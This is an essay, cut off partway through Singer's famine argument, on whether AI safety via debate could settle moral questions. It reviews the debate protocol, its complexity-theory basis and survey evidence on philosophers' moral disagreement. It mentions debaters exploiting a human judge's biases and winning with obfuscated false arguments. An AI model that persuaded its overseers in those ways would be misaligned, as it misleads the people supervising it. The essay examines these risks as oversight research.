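# What philosophers' lasting disagreement implies about using debate between AI systems to answer moral questions

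## The debate proposal and the objection from philosophy

Debate is a proposed way of supervising AI systems on questions that their supervisors cannot answer themselves. Two AI systems argue for answers to a question, a person decides which argued better, and the developers train both systems to win. Irving, Christiano and Amodei worked out the idea at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018), and other researchers have since added theorems, experiments and training runs.

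Some of the questions people most want capable AI systems to answer are moral. Philosophers have argued about such questions for more than two thousand years and still disagree about the central ones. If argument has done so little to settle them, why should a debate between AI systems, judged by a person, do better? A reply has to start from how the debate works and what would count as getting a moral question right.

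### Supervising answers that people cannot check

Developers commonly steer AI systems by asking people to rate their outputs, but this works only if people can judge those outputs well. A person can show a robot arm how to pick up a block. Nobody can demonstrate a backflip for an oddly jointed robot, but anyone can see whether the robot has done one. Irving and colleagues observe that in harder cases, answers have flaws too subtle for an unaided person to spot. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, warn that human feedback may become less effective for this reason once AI systems match or exceed people on a wide range of tasks.

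One remedy is a second system that points out flaws in the first one's answers. But a person may be unable to tell whether an alleged flaw is real, so another system is needed to find flaws in the criticism, and so on. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), Irving recalled that this series of systems had looked ridiculous until the success of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. If one system earns its reward by finding flaws and its opponent by finding flaws in that criticism, they are playing a game that one side wins and the other loses, and machine learning is very good at such games.

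### The debate game

A debate runs as follows:

1. Both debaters, Alice and Bob in the usual telling, receive a question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and picks a winner.
5. One debater's gain equals the other's loss, so each tries to make its own victory as likely as possible.

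The judge follows a simple instruction, such as to pick whoever "said the most useful true thing". In training, the system plays many of these games against itself. Human time is expensive, so a model that predicts the judge's verdicts would decide most of them. After training, the developers can skip the debate and just take the system's first answer to a question. They hope that a system trained to win debates will open with the answer that best survives attack.

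Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with the question of where to go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped here would choose it. Alice then points out that the traveler's passport will not arrive in time. Alaska looks right until Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If Alice can add nothing that would change the judge's mind, she resigns and Bali wins. The judge could have felt sure at two points while missing something that mattered, which is why the debate ends when a debater gives up rather than when the judge feels ready.

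The debate leaves out many relevant facts, such as Bali's beaches and Alaska's pleasant summers. Alice also can't switch from Alaska to Hawaii halfway through, because a debater who switches loses. This rule is meant for the end of training, when both debaters already use the best arguments available. It would be silly in a debate between people, who learn from each other as they talk.

All the debates that could follow from the question form a tree, with a fork at each statement and a branch for each possible reply. The full reason why Bali is the right answer is the whole tree, which is far too large for anyone to read. A single debate follows only one path through the tree, but the path is informative because debaters who want to win chose it. Alice attacked Bali over the passport, so presumably Alice had no better attack, and its failure is evidence that the others would have failed too.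 Similarly, an amateur who watches two professionals play one game of Go learns which is probably stronger, without being able to assess the moves.

The inference is only as good as the debaters. In the interview, Irving gave the example of a debater who asserts that there are no black swans. Exactly one exists, but the opponent is too weak to find it, so the false assertion wins.

The proposal rests on the authors' central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If it holds, they hope that two debaters who play to win will both end up telling the truth as convincingly as they can. They leave the question of where it holds to experiment. Their own first test used images of handwritten digits and a program as judge. One debater argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns revealing real pixels. The judge named the digit correctly 59.4 percent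 of the time from six pixels chosen at random. When the debaters chose the six, the true digit won 88.9 percent of the time. This comparison slightly favors debate because the judge had only two digits to choose between in the debates, although the liar could pick the most promising false digit. The true digit won only 74.4 percent of the time when the liar did not have to commit to one false digit in advance.

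Later work found a problem with the central claim. A debater may offer a false argument so tangled that neither side could find the flaw with any feasible amount of computation. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lists the absence of these "obfuscated arguments" as one of the conditions the method must meet. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes theorists' progress with new debate rules, but the original rules do not exclude such arguments.

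### What the mathematics promises

Irving and colleagues support their optimism with an analogy from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. They replace the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. Such a program can answer questions in the class P on its own. If one debater gives it a proposed solution, it can also answer questions in NP, the class whose solutions are quick to check even if they are slow to find, as with a sudoku.

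An opponent changes the picture. Alice wins a debate of two statements if there is some statement x such that, whatever statement y Bob makes in reply, the judge H still rules for Alice on the question q. In symbols, with ∃ for "there is" and ∀ for "for every":

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1

Each further statement adds another "there is" or "for every", and each addition is thought to let the same limited judge decide harder questions. If the number of statements can grow as a polynomial in the length of the question, debate with perfect play can settle every question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. This class includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of moves.

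Counting prime numbers shows how such a weak judge can decide a debate. Alice states how many primes there are below some huge number. The judge cannot count them, so Alice must also state how many lie in the lower and upper halves of the range, and the judge checks that the two figures add up to the total. If the total is false, at least one of the two figures is false too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and the process repeats until one number is left, which takes about thirty halvings for a range of a billion. The judge then tests whether that number is prime. Bob can always steer the debate to a false statement about a single number if the total was false, but has no winning reply if it was true.

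The debate proposal calls these arguments "analogies only". Under its theorem, every problem in PSPACE has some fast program that can judge debates about it, so the judge can be chosen to suit the problem. We can't choose human judges to suit ethics in that sense. The theorem also assumes that the judge never errs and that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) add in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that a winning strategy may exist without any guarantee that training can find it. They also suspect that an AI system's advantage over people will come less from computation than from having learned facts that people have not.

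Lechner and colleagues' result on judges who make mistakes is more worrying for ethics. In ordinary online learning, where a system predicts and then sees the right answer, a learner can keep its long-run share of wrong predictions about as small as the share of wrong feedback. For debate, they construct problems on which the best learner makes d mistakes under a perfect judge, but at least on the order of d times k mistakes if the judge errs k times. If d is ten, each error by the judge can cause roughly ten wrong answers. These are worst cases constructed for a proof, but a judge with a settled moral prejudice would err repeatedly in the same direction.

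### From cats and dogs to moral questions

Irving and colleagues also tried the game informally with people, and the honest debater usually won. The two debaters saw a photograph of a cat or a dog that the judge could not see, and each could reveal one pixel. Suppose Alice truthfully argues that it shows a cat and marks the location of its green eye. Bob, who has to argue for a dog, replies that the green is a blade of grass. Alice answers that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the marked area. They continue until they disagree about a single pixel, and Alice wins by revealing it.

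The authors then concede that one may accept all this about cats and dogs and still doubt that debate works for complex moral questions, and they ask, "[W]ill humans be convincible away from initially wrong moral sentiments?" They suggest choosing a subject on which people who answer alone show a known bias, and measuring whether two or three steps of debate reduce it. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, describe one candidate, a pair of résumés that differ only in whether the name at the top sounds white or Black. Nobody knows whether the applicant deserves an interview, but most people agree that the name should make no difference. The experiment is sensible, but it tests a bias that most people already reject. A question on which careful people disagree after reflection would be a different test and harder to score. Eight years after the original proposal,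 *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) still leaves "fuzzy" tasks, whose answers can't be checked automatically, to future work.

Developers would struggle to keep moral questions out of the game. The judge rewards what is useful as well as what is true, and Irving accepted in the Future of Life Institute interview that a debate about what we should do would have to go into why actions are good. Such a debate would involve both ethics and metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and whether any of them are true. If people accept the winner's answer to a moral question as correct, they are using the game as a moral oracle.

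### What a right answer could be

Suppose a woman promises a dying friend that she will give his savings to his old rowing club. Nobody else knows about the promise, and a nearby clinic could save several lives with the money. What should she do?

Philosophers approach such cases with normative theories, which are general accounts of what makes acts right or wrong. According to consequentialism, rightness depends on outcomes, so the clinic should get the money unless keeping the promise would do more good. Deontologists hold that some duties and prohibitions bind us even when breaking them would produce better results, and keeping a promise to a dying man is plausibly one such duty. Virtue ethicists ask what a person of good character would do. Loyalty and compassion conflict in this case, so virtue ethicists have to rely on practical wisdom to weigh them. Each theory has many versions, and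 rival theories often agree about a given case.

Suppose Alice argues for the clinic and Bob for the club. They can dispute what treatment costs, how many patients the clinic would reach and what exactly the woman promised, and a good debate would settle those questions. The judge may still have to decide whether a promise that nobody living could enforce outweighs several lives, and neither debater can settle that by revealing a pixel. The judge has an intuition about it, and the debaters can work on that intuition with further cases and comparisons, but this would not obviously lead to anything like a test for whether a number is prime.

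How bad that is depends on what would make a verdict correct. A moral realist holds that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks. If the claim about the woman's duty is one of these, everyone, including the judge, can be wrong about it forever. For the realist, debate succeeds only to the extent that the winning arguments lead to the truth.

Irving and Askell instead define the right answer as the one a person would give if their biases were pointed out and they had all the world's knowledge and unlimited time to think. They note that philosophers dispute whether any action is good in an objective and universal sense, and they set this sense aside as "not yet available as a target for AI training". They connect their own target with reflective equilibrium, the state in which a person's principles and judgments about cases fit together after full reflection. Debate is then a way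 to approximate very long reflection. They acknowledge that this approach has drawbacks. They expect people and cultures to keep disagreeing even at reflective equilibrium, so two judges might send the money to different places and both be right by this standard. They also find it unclear whether reflective equilibrium is well defined for actual humans.

Anti-realists deny that any moral claim is true independently of what people think or feel. Some regard moral claims as expressions of attitude, and others regard them all as false. Still others tie moral truth to a standpoint, and they can accept reflective equilibrium as what makes an answer right. Many realists also use reflective equilibrium, but as a method for finding what is right. For anti-realists who think all moral claims are false, there are no moral truths for an oracle to find. A debate might still expose factual errors and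 inconsistencies, and help people agree on what to do.

The game's central claim is about lies, so its meaning also depends on these views. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment* (2025) points out that in most debate experiments, lying means defending the answer that the dataset marks as wrong. On subjective and moral questions, neither the debaters nor the judge has such an answer to consult. A realist can still say that refuting a moral falsehood means showing that it is false. Someone who works with reflective equilibrium would say that it means showing the judge considerations that would, on full reflection, move the judge away from it. It is an open question whether either is easier than making the falsehood attractive.

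### The objection

The doubt about moral debates can be put as an argument from the history of ethics:

1. For more than two thousand years, able and informed people have argued about the central questions of ethics and answered one another's objections.
2. They have not converged, in the sense of moving over time towards the same answers.
3. The best explanation is that argument lacks the power to settle these questions. **(Disputed)**
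4. The debate game can settle a question only through argument, together with what the judge already believes or can check.
5. More time, ability, knowledge or impartiality in the arguers would not make up for what argument lacks. **(Disputed)**
6. So AI debaters, however capable, will not bring informed judges to a stable answer on the central questions of ethics.
7. So people should not use the debate game as a moral oracle for those questions.

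Two explanations of why philosophers fail to converge on moral questions differ over the disputed premises. According to the method explanation, argument lacks the power to settle these questions, so better arguers would produce better arguments on every side. According to the limits explanation, human arguers lack the time, ability, knowledge or impartiality to follow the arguments to their end. Someone who holds the limits explanation can accept the history and still predict that stronger AI systems would converge, since they might have what human arguers lack. The other premises can also be challenged. Surveys provide evidence about how little philosophers agree, and academic philosophy may be a poor model of AI debate because it has no judge and obliges nobody to concede.

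Wei Dai's *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019) interprets the record in a way that favors the limits explanation. Philosophy as people practice it looks to Dai like the debate game played without end. In mathematics a proof closes the matter, perhaps after a round or two of corrections, but in philosophy there may be no fixed number of rounds that would close every question. Dai suggests that this slowness is understandable in a method general enough to take on almost any problem. Dai compares philosophy to an imaginary computer that can revise its output any number of times and counts as having solved a problem if it eventually stops at the right answer. Nobody watching can tell whether the latest revision was the last. If philosophy is like that, argument can settle moral questions, but the debate game could still fail to settle them because it has to stop after a limited number of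 statements.

A debate with a judge nearly always yields a winner, even if the method is failing. The sign of failure would be verdicts that depend on who judged, who spoke last or where the debate was cut off. Irving and colleagues wrote in 2018 that the method is not working if each new statement still swings the judge to the other side at the end of the debate. Experimenters can measure these swings by asking for the judge's opinion after each statement. If the limits explanation is right, the swings should die down as the debaters improve. If the method explanation is right, they should persist for central moral questions even where they die down for factual ones.

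Steady verdicts would be weaker evidence of correctness than they look. Irving and Askell expect criticism to remove a judge's biases if the judge's ability is above some threshold, but expect debaters to learn to exploit those biases if it is below. They offer the threshold as an intuition and do not know which side of it people are on. A judge below it could settle early and firmly on the wrong answer, and so could a thousand judges who share the same bias.

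The rules also allow a debater to argue that a question cannot be settled. Alice might say that a promise and a life are too unlike to compare, and Bob would have to show otherwise. Irving and colleagues want judges to reward such admissions when the debater can justify them, but they add that the game is useless if the best strategy is always to plead ignorance. When that plea wins, the result is an honest admission that the objection holds for that question. Irving and Askell would then have the system choose an action that is reasonable whichever side is right, or return the question to humans for further deliberation. Deliberation takes time, which the clinic's patients may not have, and the rowing club also has to wait for the money.

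## How much philosophers disagree about ethics

Surveys can test part of the claim that philosophers have not converged on the central questions of ethics. They show that philosophers are split almost evenly among normative theories, but that large majorities agree about abortion, capital punishment and many other practical issues with a reputation for endless dispute. It is harder to find out whether the philosophers who agree reached their views independently, or whether philosophers' views are becoming more alike over time.

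### The PhilPapers surveys

The broadest evidence comes from Bourget and Chalmers's *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey* and its 2009 predecessor. In the 2009 survey, 931 faculty members from 99 departments, most of them in English-speaking countries, answered 30 philosophical questions. Students and other interested people could also take part, which brought the total to 3,226 respondents, but the 931 are the more useful group because Bourget and Chalmers had picked their departments in advance. In a parallel survey, 727 people tried to predict the results. Philosophers had quite inaccurate beliefs about what their colleagues think, so impressions of how divided the field is deserve some suspicion.

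For the second survey, Bourget and Chalmers kept the 30 questions and added 70 more. They invited the regular faculty of philosophy departments in six English-speaking countries, and philosophers elsewhere who had published in English. Of the 7,685 philosophers invited, 1,785 (23 percent) completed the survey. Everyone received 40 main questions and ten of the other 60, chosen at random, and could then answer the rest. Abortion and capital punishment were among the 60, so only about 1,100 people answered those two.

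Respondents could accept an answer or lean towards it, and the published totals count both. They could also endorse several answers, write in an alternative or say they were agnostic. The percentages leave out people who skipped a question or did not know the issue well enough to answer it.

Two of the questions need explaining. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone turns it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In the footbridge case, pushing a man off a bridge will save the five on the track below. The 2020 answers on ethics were:

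| Question | Percent who accept or lean towards each answer |
|---|---|
| Normative theory | Virtue ethics 37.0, deontology 32.1, consequentialism 30.6, other 18.2 |
| Moral realism | Realism 62.1, anti-realism 26.1, other 11.8 |
| Trolley problem | Turn the trolley 63.4, don't 13.3, other 23.4 |
| Footbridge case | Don't push 56.0, push 22.0, other 22.0 |
| Eating animals in ordinary circumstances | Meat is permissible 48.0, only other animal products are 26.5, neither is 18.4, other 9.9 |
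| First-trimester abortion | Permissible 81.7, impermissible 13.1, other 5.4 |
| Capital punishment | Impermissible 75.1, permissible 17.7, other 7.1 |

Philosophers are split almost evenly among three normative theories. Of those who chose exactly one, 38 percent chose virtue ethics, 32 percent consequentialism and 30 percent deontology. Two of these philosophers picked at random would have about a 34 percent chance of holding the same theory, compared with 33 percent if the split were even. Philosophers agree more about first-trimester abortion, where two who took a side would have a 76 percent chance of agreeing and an even split would give 50 percent.

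The most popular theory depends on which philosophers are surveyed. Virtue ethics led among all respondents, but it came last of the three in the hundred departments that Bourget and Chalmers used for comparison with 2009. Most of those departments have well-ranked PhD programs.

A clear majority of the philosophers surveyed favor moral realism, but realists disagree about what moral facts are. When a further question offered more specific views, 32 percent of those who answered chose naturalist realism, which holds that moral facts are part of the natural world, and 27 percent chose non-naturalism, which holds that they are not. Another 21 percent chose constructivism, which holds that moral truth depends on a standpoint. Eleven percent chose expressivism, which holds that moral claims express attitudes, and 5 percent chose error theory, which holds that all moral claims are false.

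Most philosophers would turn the trolley and most would not push the man off the footbridge, although both acts would kill one person to save five. They agree on these verdicts without agreeing on a theory that would explain the difference. The verdicts also depend partly on the order of the questions. Among respondents who took a side, about 89 percent would turn the trolley if they saw that problem first, but only about 78 percent would if they had already considered the footbridge problem, even though nobody had given them an argument in between. (The published table of these totals appears to have its two columns swapped, judging by the more detailed breakdown that follows it.) A person judging a moral debate might be similarly influenced by whichever comparison a debater offered first. The effect seems unusual, though. Bourget and Chalmers looked for it in nine other pairs of related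 questions and found nothing significant after correcting for the number of tests.

Specialists differ from other philosophers mostly in which views they favor, rather than in how much they agree. Setting aside "other" answers, 49 percent of specialists in normative ethics favor deontology, against 37 percent of non-specialists. They are slightly more willing to turn the trolley and slightly less willing to push the man. Among applied ethicists, 41 percent accept eating meat, against 55 percent of non-specialists. Specialists in metaethics are more likely than others to choose non-naturalism, but also more likely to choose expressivism, a very different view. Bourget and Chalmers list no significant difference between specialists and non-specialists on moral realism, abortion or capital punishment.

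We can't tell from these gaps how expertise affects people's views. In the philosophy of religion, 78 percent of specialists who take a side believe in God, compared with 17 percent of other philosophers. Studying the arguments might lead people to believe, but believers might also be more interested in studying them. The survey data don't show which way the influence runs, as Bourget and Chalmers acknowledge, and the same doubt applies to ethicists.

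The response rate was 23 percent, so the people who answered may also differ from those who didn't. Bourget and Chalmers reweighted the answers to match the profession's mix of genders and specialties, and few results moved by more than three points, but they couldn't correct for differences they had no data on. A larger limitation is that 1,430 of the 1,785 respondents identified with the analytic tradition that dominates English-language departments, and none of the questions came from non-Western traditions. The surveys therefore measure disagreement within one philosophical culture. Disagreement among all the world's moral philosophers could well be wider.

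### What ethicists think about particular issues

Two surveys aimed at ethicists provide more detailed evidence on practical issues. One philosopher ran both to test whether disagreement in ethics is widespread and evenly balanced, as some arguments for moral skepticism assume. The first, from 2022, recruited volunteers through Daily Nous and Leiter Reports, two popular philosophy websites. The analysis included 364 respondents with a doctorate or master's degree in philosophy, about nine in ten of whom named some area of ethics as a specialty or competence.

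The volunteers in the open survey may not have been typical, so the second survey began with a random sample of ten American universities that grant philosophy PhDs, along with 18 colleges. Of the 136 ethicists invited, 48 (35 percent) took part. Their answers showed broadly the same pattern as the open survey, which suggests that the volunteers were not unusual, though 48 people are too few to estimate any single percentage precisely.

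Respondents to the open survey split almost evenly over normative theory. Virtue ethics did better in the sampled survey, where 42.5 percent accepted it or leaned towards it, but no theory had a majority. Ethicists were also divided over what justifies punishment. However, most of the roughly 100 issues in the surveys had a clear majority view.

On abortion, such a majority shrinks to a nearly even split as the pregnancy advances. Among participants in the open survey who took a side, 91 percent thought abortion should be legal in the first trimester, 82.5 percent in the second, and 51 percent in the third. How much ethicists agree about abortion therefore depends on the stage of pregnancy, even among the same people holding the same theories.

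Much the same is true of meat. Most ethicists in both surveys thought it wrong to eat factory-raised meat, but answers in the open survey were very different when the question was about humanely raised animals. This may be why philosophers looked so divided in 2020, when Bourget and Chalmers asked about eating animals "in ordinary circumstances" without specifying how the animals were raised.

Other majorities were large. In the sampled survey, 98 percent thought governments were justified in allowing same-sex marriage. In the open survey, excluding the undecided, 85 percent of those who claimed expertise on punishment wanted capital punishment to be illegal, and 78 percent of those who claimed expertise on assisted dying or euthanasia thought physician-assisted death was morally permissible. Ethicists were more evenly divided over racial and gender preferences in hiring and admissions, keeping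 animals in zoos, bringing back extinct species and cutting police funding.

The tally of "most of about 100 issues" depends partly on how many easy questions are on the list, and the questions also overlap. Several are about guns, and others cover abortion one trimester at a time. In the sampled survey, everyone condemned chattel slavery, dangerous child labor, and imprisoning or killing people for their religious beliefs. More than 97 percent condemned foot binding and torture as a punishment, which means at most one person in the group of 48 disagreed on each. These agreements are real, and some are very important. But a list with more questions about how to weigh promises against lives, or one person's interests against many people's, might have shown less agreement.

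Some of the questions were about law rather than morality. The open survey asked only about the legality of capital punishment and of abortion across the trimesters, and a philosopher can think abortion wrong and still oppose a ban. The sampled survey asked about both morality and legality wherever this made sense. Its moral answers on abortion closely tracked the legal ones, so the distinction probably does not explain the agreement about abortion.

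### Whether shared politics explains the agreement

Participants in both ethicist surveys were about ten times as likely to be liberal as conservative, and about 25 times as likely to be very liberal as very conservative. Perhaps they agree about guns and executions because they share political views, and would have agreed just as much if they had never studied ethics. The philosopher Adam Elga imagines a group of advisers who always agree, so someone who has heard one adviser's opinion learns nothing new by hearing it from another. If ethicists are like that, their opinions aren't independent, and a majority of three hundred may be little better as evidence than the opinion of a few.

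The researcher who ran the surveys makes four replies to the objection. One is that an additional opinion can deserve some weight even if it isn't very independent. This is plausible, but the objection is about how much weight it deserves, which the reply doesn't address.

Another reply is that the charge of groupthink looks ad hoc. Writers on moral disagreement had nearly always assumed that ethicists agree about almost nothing, and it would be strange to accuse ethicists of thinking alike as soon as someone finds that they do agree. But the surveys are supposed to show that this reputation for disagreement is mistaken, at least on practical issues, so it can't be used as evidence that ethicists think independently.

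The reply from normative theory is better. If ethicists were prone to groupthink, we would expect them to agree about deontology and the justification of punishment too, but they do not. If a consequentialist and a deontologist each oppose capital punishment on the basis of their own theory, they have reached the same conclusion with a significant kind of independence.

I see two difficulties with it, however.

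Political parties take no position on deontology, so we would expect people to split over it even if their politics settled their views on political topics. Philosophers may also reason from verdicts to theories. A philosopher who is sure that capital punishment is wrong can reject or adjust any theory that permits it. This is a respectable way to do ethics, and the search for reflective equilibrium involves a good deal of it, but the theories then add little independent support to the verdict. *Bioethicists Today*, a survey of American bioethicists, found that their normative commitments predict their views on bioethical issues, which is compatible with reasoning in either direction.

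The remaining reply is empirical. If politics explains ethicists' views, conservative ethicists should hold standard conservative positions, but often they did not. In the open survey, 80 percent of conservatives favored background checks for all gun sales, 55 percent thought governments were justified in allowing same-sex marriage, and 47 percent thought capital punishment should be illegal. The researcher concludes that on most controversial issues, an ethicist's conservatism is not a good guide to their position.

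But the surveys included very few conservatives. In the sampled survey, their percentages are all multiples of a quarter or a third, which suggests there were four, one of whom sometimes gave no definite answer. The percentages in the open survey are consistent with a group of about twenty. The political prediction also fits the answers well on some of the most familiar issues. Only 11 percent of conservatives in the open survey thought first-trimester abortion should be legal, compared with 91 percent of all participants who took a side. Only 21 percent thought physician-assisted death was permissible.

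Conservatives are also the wrong group to test. A conservative who disagrees with other conservatives shows that politics does not dictate every conservative's views. But the liberals, who make up the majorities, may still agree because they are liberals.

A better test would compare ethicists with people who share their politics but not their training. Schwitzgebel and Rust came close to this in *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2011), which covered 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors from other departments. The ethicists held somewhat stricter views on some issues, including vegetarianism and giving to charity. This fits the 2020 PhilPapers survey, in which applied ethicists were more reluctant to accept meat-eating. If the other professors had similar politics, something else must explain the difference, perhaps the arguments ethicists encounter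 or the sort of person who goes into ethics.

Bioethicists also differ from the public in ways that party politics does not obviously explain. *Bioethicists Today* reports that they are more likely than other Americans to think abortion is permissible, but less likely to think compensating organ donors is. According to the researchers' online summary, *Survey*, 824 of the 1,713 people contacted responded, and 87 percent considered abortion permissible. The researchers also found that the field is less diverse than other academic disciplines, so its members might be alike in ways other than their politics.

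Religion may matter as much as politics for views on abortion. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, the correlation between believing in God and thinking abortion permissible was −0.65, one of the strongest between any two answers (−1 is a perfect inverse relation and 0 is none). Two thirds of the respondents were atheists or leaned that way. A profession with more believers would presumably have a smaller majority who think abortion permissible, even if its members were just as good at arguing. So at least some of the agreement on abortion seems to depend on who becomes a philosopher.

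The majorities may still be right, and argument may have helped produce them. Shared politics doesn't explain well why ethicists, who are overwhelmingly liberal, split over third-trimester abortion and disagree about racial preferences. But the number of ethicists on one side overstates how many reached that view independently, and nobody has measured by how much.

### Agreement now and movement over time

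A single survey cannot show whether philosophers are converging, because a majority of 80 percent might have grown from 50 percent, shrunk from 95 percent or stayed the same for decades. The best available evidence of change comes from comparing the two PhilPapers surveys, especially the answers of people who took part in both.

Bourget and Chalmers measured how philosophers' views changed between 2009 and 2020 using what they call swing. For each answer, they took the percentage of people who chose only that answer, subtracted the average percentage across all the answers to that question, and compared the results for the two years. Among people who took part both times, most swings were under two points, so philosophers evidently don't change their minds much in eleven years.

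The largest swing was on the trolley problem, away from the majority view. The share of these respondents who would turn the trolley fell from 75 percent in 2009 to 67 percent in 2020, while the share who would not rose from 6 percent to 11. On normative theory, consequentialism fell from 29 percent to 24, deontology fell from 23 to 21, and virtue ethics rose from 16 to 19, leaving the three more evenly split. Moral realism rose from 55 percent to 56, and anti-realism fell from 31 to 28.

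Some philosophers may be converging in a different way, towards a shared pluralism on which several theories each capture part of the truth. The share of the same respondents who fell outside the three theories rose from 32 to 37 percent, and this group includes people who combine theories as well as those who skipped the question. But part of the rise may come from the 2020 form, which made it easier to endorse more than one answer.

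A field's views can also shift without anyone changing their mind, because new people join it. Younger philosophers in the 2020 survey were more likely to think that everyone ought to be vegan, and no other answer was as strongly linked to age. The profession will move towards that view if they keep it as they replace older philosophers, but not if people grow more tolerant of meat as they age. The question was new in 2020, so there are no earlier answers to compare.

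Over longer periods, some of philosophers' moral views have clearly changed. Aristotle argued that some people are slaves by nature, whereas no ethicist in the sampled survey defended chattel slavery. We cannot tell from a survey how much of that change came from philosophical argument and how much from political struggle, economic change or the testimony of enslaved people. The same is true of today's majority views among philosophers on same-sex marriage and capital punishment. Argument may have persuaded philosophers, or their views may have changed along with those of the people around them.

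Present disagreement is just as hard to interpret. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) explains that some theorists give philosophers' disputes special weight because philosophers have the training, know one another's arguments and have spent a long time on the questions. If anyone is close to ideal conditions for moral inquiry, they probably are, so a dispute that persists among them might persist even under ideal conditions. But philosophers also disagree about what ideal conditions would be. Some think emotion distorts moral judgment, for example, while others think it can help people see what matters. Until such issues are settled, according to the entry, any confident estimate of how much disagreement would remain under ideal conditions is premature. The even split over normative theory might therefore remain however well philosophers reasoned, or further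 reasoning might narrow it.

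## The case that argument does not settle moral questions

According to the method explanation, better reasoning would not narrow the split over normative theory, because people who argue about ethics can almost always reject a premise instead of accepting an unwelcome conclusion. David Chalmers, who ran the PhilPapers surveys with David Bourget, has described in detail how this happens. He doesn't think it proves that no possible reasoner could answer moral questions, so a defender of the method explanation has to make a stronger claim than he does.

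### Less convergence than in the sciences

In *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* (2014), Chalmers argues that philosophers have converged on the truth about their big questions far less than scientists have about theirs. He counts a question as big if people working in the field at the time would call it big. His examples include how mind relates to body, whether there is a god and what the fundamental principles of morality are. He measures convergence by how much agreement on an answer grows over a period, looking at the questions that were big at the start. Questions tend to drop off the list once people agree on them, so today's big questions will look unsettled in any field.

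To measure agreement at a given time, Chalmers suggests adapting Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic that compares how often people disagree (D₁) with how often they would disagree by chance (D₂):

α = 1 − D₁/D₂

Alpha is 1 if everyone agrees and 0 if people agree no more than they would by chance. If chance means an even split between the answers, alpha in the 2020 survey is almost exactly 0 for normative theory and about 0.5 for first-trimester abortion. A proper test of the thesis would also need the same figures for 1909 and 1809 and matching surveys of mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists, but nobody has these data.

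Chalmers compares progress in mathematics and philosophy using two lists of problems. In 1900 the mathematician David Hilbert published 23 open problems, and by Chalmers's count in 2014 mathematicians had clearly solved about ten of them and partly solved seven. Bertrand Russell published *The Problems of Philosophy* in 1912. None of Russell's problems has led to universal agreement, and almost none has come close. The comparison is a little unfair to philosophers, since Hilbert was choosing targets for research while Russell was introducing beginners to old puzzles. But a better choice of list probably wouldn't close the gap.

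A common reply is that philosophers do settle questions, but a settled question stops counting as philosophy. Physics, psychology, logic and economics all grew out of philosophy in this way. Chalmers accepts much of this history but thinks it explains too little. If philosophy keeps only the questions that nobody has found a way to settle, we still need to know what makes those questions so hard. He also allows that philosophers have reached a consensus on a few moral and political questions, such as whether all people are equal. But he suggests that this consensus reflects agreement in the wider society, which would make it weak evidence that argument settles moral questions.

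### Why an opponent need not give in

Mathematicians start from axioms and scientists from observations, and nobody in either field can deny these without making their position extremely hard to defend. Chalmers calls such starting points consensus premises, and he calls an argument decisive if it uses only consensus premises and inferences that are equally hard to deny. Scientists and mathematicians have decisive arguments for strong and surprising conclusions, but philosophers have very few such arguments.

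Facts alone rarely help, because a philosopher needs a further premise to get from them to a moral conclusion. In the rowing club case, a deontologist can accept every figure about the clinic and still deny that the lives outweigh the promise.

Philosophers have a saying that one person's modus ponens is another person's modus tollens. Suppose two people agree that if P is true, Q is true. One believes P and infers Q, while the other can't believe Q and infers that P is false. Both inferences are valid, so logic can't settle whether they should accept Q or reject P.

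Arguments can still rule out some views under these conditions. Chalmers asked philosophers online for arguments that nearly all their colleagues think succeed. One candidate was the objection that simple versions of utilitarianism, the form of consequentialism on which only well-being counts, would approve of forcibly taking one person's organs to save others. But utilitarians can retreat to a two-level theory, on which people should follow ordinary moral rules in daily life and calculate consequences directly only on special occasions. The objection therefore eliminates the simple versions but not utilitarianism as a whole. Chalmers thinks that arguments typically eliminate a small part of the range of possible views, the remaining views split into more refined versions, and the process repeats. He calls the result "sophisticated disagreement".

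Chalmers argues that an opponent who can easily reject each argument for a thesis can usually reject the whole collection easily too. Combining arguments is therefore unlikely to settle a philosophical question the way a series of experiments usually establishes a scientific theory. New methods have not brought much agreement on the big questions either, although over the last century or so philosophers have borrowed from formal logic, psychology and neuroscience, and have run experiments on people's intuitions.

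This account comes close to restating what it is meant to explain. Opponents can easily deny moral premises, but the account doesn't explain why. Chalmers considers seven deeper explanations, including the absence of any truth to find, disputes that are really about words, and the distance between philosophical claims and clear data. He thinks each may be partly right, but that even together they don't explain enough. The method explanation holds only if the cause lies in the questions or in argument itself, but Chalmers finds it somewhat more plausible that human minds in particular are poorly suited to philosophical questions.

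### The drowning child

Peter Singer's essay "Famine, Affluence, and Morality" shows how premise denial works in practice. Singer wrote it in 1971, when millions of refugees from East Bengal lacked food, shelter and medical care. Giving What We Can's *Famine, Affluence and Morality, by Peter Singer* reprints the text. The argument runs:

1. Suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are bad.
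2. If we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it.
3. By giving to relief agencies, people in rich countries can prevent such suffering and death without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance.
4. So people in rich countries ought to give, and it is wrong not to.

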